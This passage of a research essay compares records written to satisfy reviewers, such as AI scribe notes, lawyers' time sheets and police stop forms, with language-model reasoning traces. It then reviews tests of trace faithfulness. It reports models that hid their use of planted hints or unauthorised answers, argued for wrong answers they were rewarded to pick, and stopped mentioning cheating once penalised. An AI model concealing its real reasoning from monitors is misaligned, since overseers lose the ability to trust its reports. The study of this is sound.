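Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, studied one such scribe in 14 American emergency departments. After adjustment for differences between patients, 9.4% of notes written with the scribe contained text copied forward from earlier documentation, compared with 18.3% of conventional notes. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per note with the scribe but spent about as long editing as they did without it.

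The clinicians chose when to use the scribe, and half of those who used it did so for about 16% of their notes or less. They may have chosen visits with a clear story, for which they would have copied less anyway. Kashiouris and colleagues also did not check the notes for accuracy, omissions or invented content. Less copying removes one way for old errors to spread, but the scribe can introduce new errors.

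In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors at a Californian health system checked AI-drafted notes from their own clinics in 2024. Of 356 drafts, 64 (18%) left out something the doctor would have included and 41 (11.5%) contained something nobody had said. The doctors judged that 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft contained an instruction for a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes.

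These are error rates for drafts, not signed notes. The doctors checked the drafts from memory, usually within a few hours of the visit, so they may have missed plausible mistakes that a comparison with the recording would have revealed. The system may also have improved since 2024. But *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* describes omissions in all six products tested, so the problem was not limited to one company.

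Safety depends on the doctor's review, which is hard to observe. In the Californian pilot, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 of 960 drafts unchanged. Some of those drafts probably needed no changes, since the doctors found no fault with about two-thirds of the drafts they formally checked. An unedited note could therefore mean that the doctor either read a good draft carefully or signed the note without reading it.

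Good presentation may make careful checking less likely. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compares 18 pairs of notes on the same appointments, one by a clinician and one by AI. The trial's reviewers scored the AI notes higher than the clinicians' for organisation (4.67 out of 5 compared with 3.89) but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 compared with 4.83). Eighteen pairs are too few to establish such a small difference in accuracy, but they do show that a note can look much better organised without being any more accurate.

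### What AI scribes do to bills

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors in San Francisco before and after they gained access to an AI scribe, with colleagues who had no scribe as a control for general trends. It measured billing in relative value units, the points Medicare uses to price a doctor's work. Doctors with a scribe billed 0.04 more units per visit and 1.81 more per week, worth about $3,044 a year per doctor. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week, which explains part of the weekly increase. Insurers did not reject a larger share of their claims.

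Other reported gains are much larger. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) cites a health system that took in $1,004 more per provider each month, about four times the San Francisco figure. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) cites a system in Virginia where billed work rose by 11% with a scribe, but the scribe's vendor supplied that figure and the brief describes no comparison group.

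The increase could mean that doctors now get paid for work they used to leave out of their notes, or that the notes exaggerate the work. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell which. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* favours the first explanation for a shift towards higher billing codes at six health systems between 2018 and 2024. However, Medicare changed its rules for office visits in 2021. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also lists changes in coding guidelines as another reason for the rise.

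Insurers have looked for diagnoses that do not match the treatment. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* describes an analysis in which many maternity patients with a serious anaemia on their records never received a transfusion or other appropriate treatment. A critic quoted by HFMA replied that doctors often manage anaemia after childbirth with iron or observation, so a missing transfusion does not make the diagnosis wrong. This makes it hard to judge a note from the bill and the treatment alone.

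A recording would be better evidence. Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare the audio with the signed note, similar to what Berdahl and colleagues did with observers in the room. But some AI scribes do not store recordings or transcripts, according to GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress.

Vendors also have a financial reason to shape the drafts. Dai and colleagues describe companies that first sold scribes as a way to save doctors time and now advertise higher revenue. A scribe designed to support higher bills could recreate the pressure of the old payment rules, even if every sentence it wrote were new.

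### Reasoning that would fit any case

The sentence about the feeding tube is poor evidence because the note would contain it whether or not the tube was still there. How much a sentence s should change a reader's belief in a fact F depends on the ratio

p(s | F) / p(s | not F).

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "feeding tube in place" appears in 98% of notes on patients who have a tube and 2% of notes on patients who don't. The phrase is then 49 times as likely to appear if the patient has a tube, so a reader who began with even odds can be 98% sure that the tube is there. If copying raises the 2% to 70%, the phrase is only 1.4 times as likely, and the same reader can be only 58% sure.

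The equivalent failure in a language model is reasoning text that would fit any case. "I have checked the edge cases" gives a reader little information if the model writes it just as often when it has checked nothing. The openers that fooled Zhao and colleagues' graders were an extreme example. The generic planning in Zhou and Tao's models was harder to recognise because a real attempt at a programming problem might begin the same way.

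A model usually starts a new problem without access to its earlier traces, so it does not copy them forward as a clinician copies notes. Reinforcement learning can still spread stock phrases, as it did with the openers. Models also learn stock phrases from their training text, including traces from older models, so generic reasoning does not prove that a grader rewarded it.

A search for duplicate text would miss much of this repetition, because a model can write the same empty statement in different words each time. Steinkamp and colleagues could count repeated words because clinicians copied them exactly.

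## Legal files and time records written for reviewers

Legal writers often know in advance who will check their work and what wording that person accepts. Lawyers record their hours for clients and fee auditors, who decide what to pay. Judges in government agencies write decisions that a court may overturn. Police officers write down why they stopped or arrested someone, and lawyers and judges read the account later.

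| Record | Reviewer | Wording that passes | What it can replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's time entry | Client, fee auditor or court | A plausible task with a plausible number of hours | The time each task really took |
| Disability decision | Federal court | A standard sentence that the claimant is "not entirely credible" | The reason for disbelieving this claimant |
| Police stop form | Supervisor and, rarely, a court | "High crime area" or "furtive movements" | What this person did |
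| Testimony about a drug arrest | Trial judge | The suspect dropped the drugs | A search without legal grounds |

The evidence that these records differ from what happened is mostly weaker than the evidence on clinical notes. Berdahl and colleagues put observers in the room with the doctors, but research on time sheets and judges' decisions relies on surveys, admissions, accidentally disclosed documents and patterns across many records.

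### How lawyers record time

Lawyers who bill hourly multiply the hours they work by a fixed rate, often dividing each hour into six-minute units, as the seminar paper *Hourly Billing* explains. A typical entry gives the date, the lawyer, a short description and the time. Verdict (2014), a legal commentary site, describes a lawyer who counted even the shortest telephone call as three-tenths of an hour because of the time lost in stopping and restarting other work. At an illustrative rate of $300 an hour, a two-minute call would cost the client $30 if billed as one six-minute unit and $90 under this lawyer's rule, with the same description on the bill. The client could have timed the call, being on the line, but not the research the lawyer did afterwards.

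Block billing puts several tasks under one total, such as "research time limit, draft motion, call client: 6.0 hours". A reviewer can't tell whether the research took one hour or five. According to the blog Ethics Alarms (2017), a block can also hide padding, or work by junior staff that the firm charged at a partner's rate.

A client who bans block billing gets a separate time for each task instead of one total. That helps if the lawyer timed each task. But a lawyer who fills in the sheet from memory at the end of the week can guess the separate times as easily as the total, and the itemised version will look more exact.

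ABA Journal's *Red-flag billing practices chronicled* summarises an analysis of legal invoices from about 100 companies. In 2015, 40% of the lawyers submitted block bills, and 21% rounded their time up to the next hour or half hour. For a partner billing 2,000 hours a year, the rounding could add about $29,000. The two firms that did the analysis help companies control legal costs, so they had an interest in finding waste. Invoices also give only indirect evidence of rounding. A single entry of 1.5 hours may be exact, but a lawyer whose entries are nearly all in whole or half hours is probably rounding.

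### What lawyers admit about their bills

The law professor William Ross (2007), in *How Widespread Is Unethical Billing?*, describes most evidence of billing irregularities as anecdotal. To get a better measure, he surveyed lawyers across the United States in 1991, 1995 and 2007. Overlawyered's *Bill padding, and lots of it* (2007) reports that 54.6% of respondents in 2007 admitted to sometimes performing unnecessary tasks to increase their hours, up from 40.3% in 1995. Over the same period, the share who admitted double billing, or charging two clients for the same time, rose from 23% to 34.7%.

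When a lawyer does an unnecessary task because someone will pay for it, and records the time correctly, the payment rule has changed the work but the record is still accurate. Double billing is different, because the lawyer bills the same time to more than one client.

Two-thirds of the lawyers also had specific knowledge of bill padding (charging for work that nobody did), according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers Admit to Inflating Bills*. Law Department Management Blog's *High rate of bill padding, according to 1996 survey?* objects to an identical figure from Ross's earlier survey. Respondents who knew of padding weren't necessarily admitting to it, and the figure doesn't show when the padding happened or how much there was. Many respondents could have known about the same few cases.

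Parker and Ruschena (2011), in *The Pressures of Billable Hours*, report that Lisa Lerman, who studies legal ethics, similarly found it "commonplace" for lawyers to add hours to time sheets, or to charge an undisclosed premium in the form of extra hours. Lawyers facing discipline for padding often argue that they meant only to charge such a premium. In one case that Verdict recounts, a partner added three hours to the 2.5 that a junior lawyer had worked. The client found out only because it received the underlying time records by mistake. The bill alone would probably not have raised suspicion, since 5.5 hours is not unusual for a legal task.

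Courts can miss inflated hours too. Ethics Alarms reports that three law firms admitted counting some hours twice in a case against State Street Bank, after a court had approved $75 million in fees. The firms called it a mistake. Reviewers don't always punish what they find. In an article on a billing fraud case in Washington, Lerman argues that the disciplinary bodies and the court went to great lengths to avoid addressing the lawyer's dishonesty.

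Time records can also understate the work. Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Billing Efficiency and Write Downs* (2023) asked partners why they left some of their own hours unreported. The most common reason was that they had spent the time learning an unfamiliar area of law, and the third most common was that they had spent it correcting a junior lawyer's work. Clients probably resist paying for either, so these omissions, like padding, bring the record closer to what a client expects to see.

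It is less clear how far hourly billing causes the dishonesty. In Ross's 1991 survey, about 7% of both private lawyers and corporate counsel thought it encouraged fraud substantially, and another 27% of private lawyers and 38% of corporate counsel thought it did so moderately. Parker and Ruschena cite a research review by Herbert Kritzer, which concludes that the fee arrangement may affect the form of misconduct but not how likely it is. For example, a lawyer on a fixed fee might cut corners instead of adding hours.

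The firm also grades the time sheet. Parker and Ruschena describe a survey by Susan Fortney in which lawyers reported that their bonuses and promotions depended on how far they exceeded a minimum number of hours. The client wants a bill that looks reasonable, and the firm wants more hours. A lawyer can satisfy both by recording a generous number of hours with a plausible description.

Computer logs can provide a separate check. The D.C. Bar's *Hearing Committee Report* describes a disciplinary case in which the evidence on alleged improper billing included a log from the lawyers' document-review software. The accused lawyer demanded proof that the log was accurate and complete. Even a perfect log would miss time spent thinking or reading on paper. An expert could review the whole file, though legal protection for lawyers' working papers can limit such a review.

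### The credibility template

The US Social Security Administration pays benefits to people whose disabilities prevent them from working. Its administrative law judges hear disputed claims, and claimants who lose can appeal to a federal court. In *Bjornson v. Astrue*, Judge Richard Posner (2012) reviewed one such decision for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago.

Christine Bjornson had severe headaches after what appeared to be nine operations on her brain and spine. She testified that she spent most of the day lying down. An employment expert told the hearing that she could work as a clerk if she could sit or stand as she wished, but that she could do no job if she had to lie down for an hour a day at irregular times. Her claim therefore depended heavily on whether the administrative law judge believed her.

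The decision contained a standard passage that the agency had drafted for its judges to insert. According to the passage, her condition could cause her symptoms, but her statements about them were "not credible to the extent they are inconsistent with" the judge's assessment of her ability to work.

Posner objected that the template "gets things backwards". A judge has to decide how far to believe a claimant about her headaches before deciding how much work she can do. The template implies that the judge decided how much she could work first, then used that to decide whether to believe her. An earlier version called claimants "not entirely credible", which did not show how much of their testimony the judge had accepted. The government defended the template as an indispensable aid to overworked judges, but when the court asked its lawyer what the template meant, he admitted that he did not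 know.

The rest of the decision shows that the administrative law judge had not reasoned in the order the template implied. He had concluded that Bjornson could work because he thought she was exaggerating. He gave specific reasons for doubting her evidence, which Posner could check. The administrative law judge suggested that a doctor had supported her claim out of sympathy for a patient, but an Illinois state agency had hired that doctor, who did not know her, to examine her. The administrative law judge also relied on her ability to wash, dress and shop, but she had never claimed to be immobile and had testified that she had one or two good days a week.

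Specific reasons are riskier for the writer than vague ones, because a reviewer can more easily show that they are wrong. The Seventh Circuit tried to remove the advantage of being vague by faulting decisions that offered the template without further explanation. Wisconsin Law Journal (2014) reports that the court had to repeat the criticism in *Pierce v. Colvin*, where the same wording appeared. In a later case covered by The Indiana Lawyer, the only explanation was that a claimant's complaints were "not reasonably consistent with the overall evidence of record", which the court also criticised as boilerplate.

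The template is therefore an awkward example of appeal-proof wording, since judges kept using it after an appeal court had rejected it. They may have kept it because it saved time, or because it did little harm when they also gave better reasons. Published cases don't show how often it survived appeal. A claimants' lawyer told the ABA Journal (*Posner opinion takes aim at denial of disability benefits*) that the Seventh Circuit published most of its reversals in these cases but left most decisions upholding the agency unpublished.

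### Why the *Chenery* rule works both ways

Under the Supreme Court's decision in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), a court must judge an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave for it. The agency's lawyers can't defend the decision later with new ones. In *Spiva v. Astrue* (2010), the Seventh Circuit complained that government lawyers often did this in disability cases by using evidence that the administrative law judge had apparently not relied on. They did it again in Bjornson's case, arguing that all medical evidence from after June 2005 was irrelevant, although the administrative law judge had ruled that he could consider it.

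The rule encourages officials to write down their real reasons, because a reason they leave out can't help them on appeal. It also stops a lawyer from inventing an explanation once the case reaches court. But officials write before they know which reason will persuade the court, and they can't add another later, so they have an incentive to include any reason that might help, even one that played no part in the decision.

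The strength of that incentive depends on how the court treats a mixture of good and bad reasons. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose an official has one real reason and could add two others, and each has an independent 50% chance of satisfying the court.

| What the court requires | Chance of success with one reason | Chance of success with three reasons |
|---|---|---|
| At least one sound reason | 50% | 87.5% |
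| Every stated reason to be sound | 50% | 12.5% |

An official does better by padding a decision with extra reasons if one sound reason is enough to uphold it, but by giving only the strongest reason, which may not be the real one, if a single bad reason can invalidate it. In disability cases, government lawyers asked courts to overlook mistakes as "harmless error", meaning errors that would not have changed the result. *Spiva* criticises them for stretching that idea too far. A court that accepted their argument would be closer to the lenient row of the table.

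Neither approach tests whether a stated reason influenced the decision. The consistency reward in *CLARITY* had the same limit, since it checked only whether a model's reasoning agreed with its answer. *Chenery* requires the reasons to date from the decision, so a lawyer can't supply them years later, but an official can still decide first and look for reasons before signing.

### Scripted grounds for police stops

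In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court allowed police to stop a person briefly on reasonable suspicion if the officer could point to specific facts. New York City officers recorded those facts on a form. *Following the Script* (Fagan and Geller, 2015) analysed about 4.6 million of these forms from 2004 to 2012.

Officers used to explain each stop in their own words, but after a legal settlement in 2003 they ticked boxes instead. The city and the people who had sued it agreed on nine main reasons, drawn from case law and meant to survive a constitutional challenge, so the form gave officers wording that courts were likely to accept. Officers could also tick "other" and write in details, and the back of the form listed additional circumstances.

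Over the nine years, officers gave more reasons for each stop, but used the form's space for individual detail less often:

- The average number of reasons per stop rose from 3.0 to 3.8.
- The share of stops with five or more reasons rose from 16.5% to 29.5%.
- The share citing evasive or furtive behaviour, which could mean little more than glancing at an officer, rose from about 40% in 2004 to over 60% in 2011.
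- The share citing an "other" reason fell from nearly 30% to just under 20%.

Fagan and Geller acknowledge that better training could explain the longer lists, and that officers may have avoided "other" because it meant more writing. The comparison with crime figures is harder to explain innocently. Officers ticked the box for a high-crime area in more than half of all stops, and about equally often in the safest fifth of precincts and the most dangerous fifth. A reader could therefore learn almost nothing from the tick about how dangerous the precinct was.

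Fagan and Geller found similar results when they compared smaller areas, which makes it less likely that small pockets of crime within safe precincts explain this. Another possible explanation is that the full wording of the box refers to a high incidence of the type of offence under investigation. An officer looking for car thieves could therefore tick it truthfully in a precinct with many car thefts but little crime overall. A comparison with overall crime rates would not detect this.

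In another test, Fagan and Geller predicted the number of stops in each precinct from its population, crime, policing and social conditions, then added the reasons officers had given. If those reasons reflected what officers had seen, adding them should have improved the predictions. In five of the seven models, the explained share of the variation rose by 10 percentage points or less. It rose much more for suspected drug offences, from 29% to 52%, and for trespass, from 30% to 57%. Part of the improvement was circular, because officers tended to explain drug stops by ticking "drug transaction". The test also used precinct totals, so it can't show whether a particular officer's reason was true.

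About nine in ten stops led to no further police action, and officers found a gun in only 0.15% of them. The officers' reasons therefore predicted crime poorly, but an officer can honestly report a movement that turns out to be harmless.

Supervisors also graded officers, and some threatened to penalise those who made too few stops. The number of stops rose from under 100,000 in 2003 to more than 685,000 in 2011. Officers needed a reason for every stop, but because courts rarely examined individual stops, the reason seldom had to stand up to close questioning. The data begin after checkboxes replaced the written accounts, so they can't separate the effect of the form from that of the pressure for more stops. *The End of Intuition Based High Crime Areas*, a later article Fagan co-wrote, discloses that he was an expert witness for people who sued the city over the stops.

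Gould and Mastrofski (2004), in *Suspect Searches*, used direct observation of police in a medium-sized American city to assess whether their searches met constitutional standards. Harcourt, in *Unconstitutional Police Searches and Collective Responsibility*, reports their estimate that officers broke the rules in 30% of 115 searches and in 46% of those that were part of a stop-and-frisk. A panel of defence lawyers, prosecutors and retired judges checked a sample of the ratings and agreed with 90% of them.

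Most of the illegal searches in the study led to no arrest, charge or citation, so a court would probably never hear of them. Court records can therefore miss much of this misconduct. The study compared the searches with the law, not with what officers wrote about them, so it doesn't estimate how often officers wrote something false.

### Police testimony after *Mapp*

In *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), the Supreme Court barred state prosecutors from using evidence that police had found in an unreasonable search. Until then, a New York officer could admit to searching someone without good reason and still secure a conviction, but after the ruling that admission could lose the case. But if a suspect had dropped drugs on the ground, the officer could legally pick them up and make an arrest.

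This change in the rules allows a before-and-after comparison of similar cases in one city, which the clinical studies lack. Oaks (1970), in *Exclusionary Rule in Search and Seizure*, describes how Columbia law students examined New York court files on minor narcotics cases for six months before *Mapp* and the same six months a year later. The students recorded how officers claimed to have found the drugs. In *People v. McMurty*, Judge Irving Younger (1970) quotes counts from Barlow's study of Manhattan arrests, which may draw on the same files.

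| Officers | Arrests with drugs hidden on the person, before and after | Complaints that the suspect dropped the drugs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Narcotics squad | 35% → 3% | 205 → 298 |
| Uniformed | 31% → 9% | 69 → 128 |
| Plainclothes | 24% → 4% | 32 → 55 |

Some of this change could have been honest, because if officers had stopped making illegal searches, cases with hidden drugs would have disappeared and dropped drugs would have made up a larger share of the rest. But the number of dropped packets would have stayed about the same, and it rose from 306 to 481 while total arrests in the students' files fell by 27%.

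Officers had little to gain by inventing a drop in the 306 earlier cases, so some suspects really did throw their drugs away. Oaks also gives a lawful explanation for the increase. Police and prosecutors told him that an officer without a warrant might rush at a suspect, hoping the suspect would panic and drop the drugs in plain sight. If officers did this more often after *Mapp*, true drops would have increased. Oaks tried to repeat the study elsewhere but could not find another police department with the necessary records.

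The rule probably changed what officers did as well as what they reported. The narcotics squad's arrests fell by about half. The students took this as a sign that most of its earlier arrests had been illegal and that its later ones were legal. Oaks thought the fall was some evidence of earlier illegality but no evidence that the later arrests were legal. If both conduct and testimony changed, the result would resemble OpenAI's experiment, in which the penalised model cheated less often but stopped writing about it when it did cheat.

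Younger, who had practised in these courts before becoming a judge, thought that officers had learned the new account by trial and error. For the first few months they told the truth, and judges threw out the evidence. Then they discovered that a dropped packet made the arrest legal. They began to describe one in case after case, often in identical words, in what lawyers called "dropsy" testimony.

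McMurty's case shows why a judge had trouble acting on this pattern. The officer testified that McMurty dropped a container of marijuana as the patrol car stopped nearby. McMurty testified that he kept it in his pocket, because he knew from several earlier convictions that an illegal search was his only defence. Younger found each account believable on its own. New York law required the defendant to prove that the search was illegal, so Younger reluctantly admitted the evidence.

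New York's highest court later kept that rule in *People v. Berrios*. The majority found no valid proof that all officers lied, and objected that a change after *Mapp* was not necessarily caused by it. Chief Judge Fuld dissented and wanted prosecutors to prove that such searches were legal. He relied partly on a concession from the Manhattan district attorney's office, which prosecuted many of these cases. The office reported that judges, lawyers and police officials widely believed officers tailored their testimony in a substantial share of dropsy cases, though nobody could say how large a share.

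The district attorney also warned against applying the new rule only to dropped drugs, since a dishonest officer could switch to another familiar story. A former New York officer wrote in the Los Angeles Times (1996) that police across the country were swearing that drugs had been in plain view or that suspects had agreed to a search. He doubted that so many drug users were so careless.

Much of the later evidence also consists of opinions. According to Vice, 76% of officers in a 1987 Chicago study agreed that police frequently bent the facts to establish legal grounds. *Tip of the Iceberg* (2005) quotes the law professor Christopher Slobogin, whose review found a "widespread belief" that false police testimony was common. Officers and lawyers are well placed to know how common false statements are, but their estimates can't replace a count.

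Video can settle an individual case. The New York Times' *‘Testilying’ by Police* (2018) describes an officer's account of finding a gun in a laundry bag at the doorway of a Bronx apartment. Footage from a hallway camera showed no bag or gun there. Officers did find a gun inside the apartment, but little connected it to the woman they had arrested. Prosecutors dropped the case when her lawyer tried to play the video in court.

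## Tests that tell a working record from a performance

The hallway video could contradict the officer because it recorded the event separately from the officer's account. To check a model's trace, researchers also need evidence from outside the trace. They can damage the trace and see whether the answer changes, plant an influence and see whether the trace mentions it, or read the answer from the model's activations. They can also check each step against the problem, or measure how well a monitor predicts the model's behaviour from the text. The same trace can pass some of these tests and fail others.

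### Cutting or corrupting the trace

If a model needs its written reasoning, damaging that reasoning should change its answer. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). In some runs they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, and in others they inserted a mistake and let the model continue. A changed answer suggests that the model was relying on the text, while an unchanged one suggests that it had already settled on its answer.

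The two versions gave largely the same results. Reliance on the trace varied considerably between tasks and was not strongly correlated with how much the trace improved accuracy. It was greatest on two sets of logical reasoning questions, perhaps because the models could hardly answer them without writing out their reasoning. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that larger models tended to be less faithful by this measure, which fits that explanation if they can solve more problems in their activations.

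The same method can show where in a trace the reasoning stops affecting the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) estimates the point at which the open model GPT-OSS-20B has formed its final answer. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the text before that point, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they corrupted 20% of the text after it. The later text often included steps in which the model challenged or rechecked its answer, but these had little or no effect on the outcome.

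A corruption test can mislead whether or not the answer changes. The answer may change for a trivial reason, because many traces end with a line such as "The answer is 12" and a model may copy it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) removed only that line from traces on grade-school mathematics problems and kept all the reasoning. Corrupting the end of the trace then had almost 20 times less effect on a 3-billion-parameter model, so most of the apparent reliance on the last few steps was reliance on that line. The finding covers open models of up to 32 billion parameters and only traces that end with such a line, which is the usual format in standard benchmarks.

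An unchanged answer is ambiguous too, because a model may notice the corruption in a trace and correct it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that gave the right answer after a corrupted trace. To check whether they had ignored the trace and solved the problem again, the researchers hid the question and left only the corrupted trace. In some cases the models, especially the larger ones, still recovered the right answer, so they must have used the trace.

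Researchers can also delete one step at a time. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes this as a stricter test than cutting the trace off, because it shows whether a particular step is necessary, not just whether the text before the cut was enough. But it can miss steps that back each other up. If a model works out a figure in step 2 and again in step 5, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, but deleting both might change it.

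### Planting a hint

In April 2025, Anthropic published a test of whether models disclose that they used a hint. Its researchers gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, multiple-choice questions with hints added. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. In another, the model was told that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, given the answer, and left to decide whether to use it. After checking that a model was using the hint, the researchers looked for any mention of it in the reasoning trace.

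Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average, so the models were not leaving it out to save space.

Anthropic also rewarded an earlier version of Claude for correct answers to hard mathematics and programming problems, expecting it to rely more on its trace and so reveal more. The rate at which it admitted using hints rose by a relative 63% on one evaluation and 41% on another, then levelled off at 28% and 20% despite much more training.

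In a further experiment, the hints pointed to wrong answers, and the researchers rewarded models for choosing those answers. The models learned to choose them on more than 99% of questions. In most test settings, they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of their traces and often argued for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, the model gets a medical question about what increases cancer risk, with a hint that points to fish, and writes a long argument that fish is the answer.

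This bears on why models leave shortcuts out of their reasoning, because the reward was for the choice of answer and Anthropic describes no penalty for mentioning the hint. The models still left out the shortcut nearly as consistently as OpenAI's penalised model did, whereas OpenAI's unpenalised model described its cheating openly. The tasks may explain the difference, since choosing the hinted letter takes no planning, while getting a program past its tests usually takes some. Anthropic similarly warns that its questions were too easy to require written reasoning, and that a model might be unable to leave out its real reasoning on harder ones. Within the experiment, though, the models mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

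A failed hint test is fairly strong evidence that the trace leaves something out. Passing shows much less, because a model can name the hint and still misdescribe how it used it, or omit another influence that nobody planted. Pass rates also depend on how strictly the judge defines an admission, and researchers learn nothing from the test when a model ignores the hint.

### Reading the answer before the trace states it

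Boppana and colleagues looked for the final answer inside the model instead of changing the prompt or the trace. As described earlier, they stopped traces at successive points and compared a probe, a forced answer and a monitor.

The probe needed to combine activations from across the text so far. On the recall questions, which had four options, it predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. A simpler probe that read one token at a time was right 32% of the time. Training the first type of probe on random labels gave 28% accuracy, so its success depended on real information in the activations.

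The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was told to infer which option the model was heading for, without solving the question, and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

The difference in pace that Boppana and colleagues reported is

|slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|,

which they averaged over successive 5% segments of the trace. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% over a whole trace while the monitor's rises from 5% to 95%. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.90, and the difference is 0.80. The text told the monitor a great deal that was already in the activations. If the probe instead rises from 30% to 90% and the monitor from 20% to 85%, the difference is only 0.05, because the answer was taking shape inside the model about as fast as it appeared in the text.

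| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall (MMLU-Redux) | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, recall (MMLU-Redux) | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The probe and the forced answer work differently, so their agreement strengthens the result. But these numbers are differences between slopes, so 0.417 does not mean that 42% of the text was performative. A value near zero also does not mean that the trace revealed everything, because a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would also score zero. On the science questions, the probe was somewhat ahead. The monitor's instructions to be cautious and not to guess too early may have widened the gap on the recall questions.

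Two of DeepSeek-R1's responses show the contrast. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe predicted the answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The other question was about a line of Python code. The model was reasoning toward an answer that would have been right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer had reached 90%. At step 38 the model noted that the question specified Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed along with the text.

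Whether a question needs reasoning also depends on the model, since a small model may have to reason through a question that a large one answers from memory. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the probe's accuracy on the recall questions started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

To test whether the models' second thoughts were genuine, Boppana and colleagues picked out the 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. In these responses, 2.0% of steps contained backtracking, a sudden realisation or a reconsideration, compared with 4.5% in the rest. Such steps therefore mostly accompanied real uncertainty. But the confident responses still contained them about half as often as the others, so the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large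 shifts in belief is too strong.

The timing was less clear. On the recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe as in other stretches, but this did not hold on the science questions. With GPT-OSS, the written change sometimes came before the shift in the probe. The results also varied with the shift size and number of steps the researchers chose. These findings are compatible with the late rechecking in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, since a trace can contain real doubts early and empty ones later.

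A probe can show that an answer is readable from the activations, but this doesn't show that the model has committed to it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, therefore both read the activations and damaged the text. They studied nine open models on seven sets of reasoning questions. At each step, they estimated from the activations whether the model had committed to the correct answer, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. In 58% of the mismatches, the internal estimate was barely changing while the model was still writing.

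Replacing the text at such steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, within the margin of error, so much of it was probably not needed. However, the researchers' measure of the text is crude, because it counts a trace as undecided until the answer itself appears, even if any reader could have predicted it from the argument so far.

### Checking each step

A program can check a trace against the problem if the problem has a known structure. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, September 2026) used artificial grade-school problems of this kind. In one problem, the solver must find the number of organs in a salt marsh, given the number of manatees there, the number of organs of each type in a manatee, and an irrelevant fact about walruses. All arithmetic wraps round at 23, so 21 + 18 = 16.

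A trace is valid if it defines every quantity before using it, uses exactly the inputs each step requires, gets the arithmetic right and ends with the quantity in the question. The researchers trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch, only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems.

| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
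|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, just over half of these invalid traces looked fine on their own. The arithmetic was right and every name had a definition, but when the program compared the trace with the problem, it found a wrong input or a quantity that did not belong. A model can use a wrong input and still get the right answer by luck. In the manatee problem, each marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands, so a model that adds the wrong 21 still gets the right total.

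These models had learned from correct examples, without a grader or any reward for concealing their reasoning. Their traces became unreliable simply because the problems were longer than those in training.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces to separate a trace's validity from its usefulness. One model, trained on traces from other problems, solved 82% of problems within the training range, though none of its traces was valid. A model trained to answer without a trace did slightly better, at 88%, so the mismatched traces did not help.

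Scrambled traces, by contrast, helped. When the researchers shuffled the words in the first 30% of each training trace's sentences, the model solved 75% of 15-operation problems, although again none of its traces passed the check. The model with no trace solved 25%.

An invalid trace can therefore contain useful computation. Validity does not guarantee faithfulness either. Claude, for example, explained an addition by correctly describing how to carry the 1, but it had added the numbers a different way. Puduppully and colleagues state that they did not measure faithfulness and that results from such small models do not transfer directly to leading ones. Most real tasks also lack the exact structure that automatic checking requires.

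### Scoring what a monitor can detect

OpenAI's monitorability evaluations avoid the question of how the model really reasoned. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, measure whether a monitor can correctly predict some property of the model's behaviour. They need to know the truth in order to mark the monitor's predictions, and they establish it in three ways:

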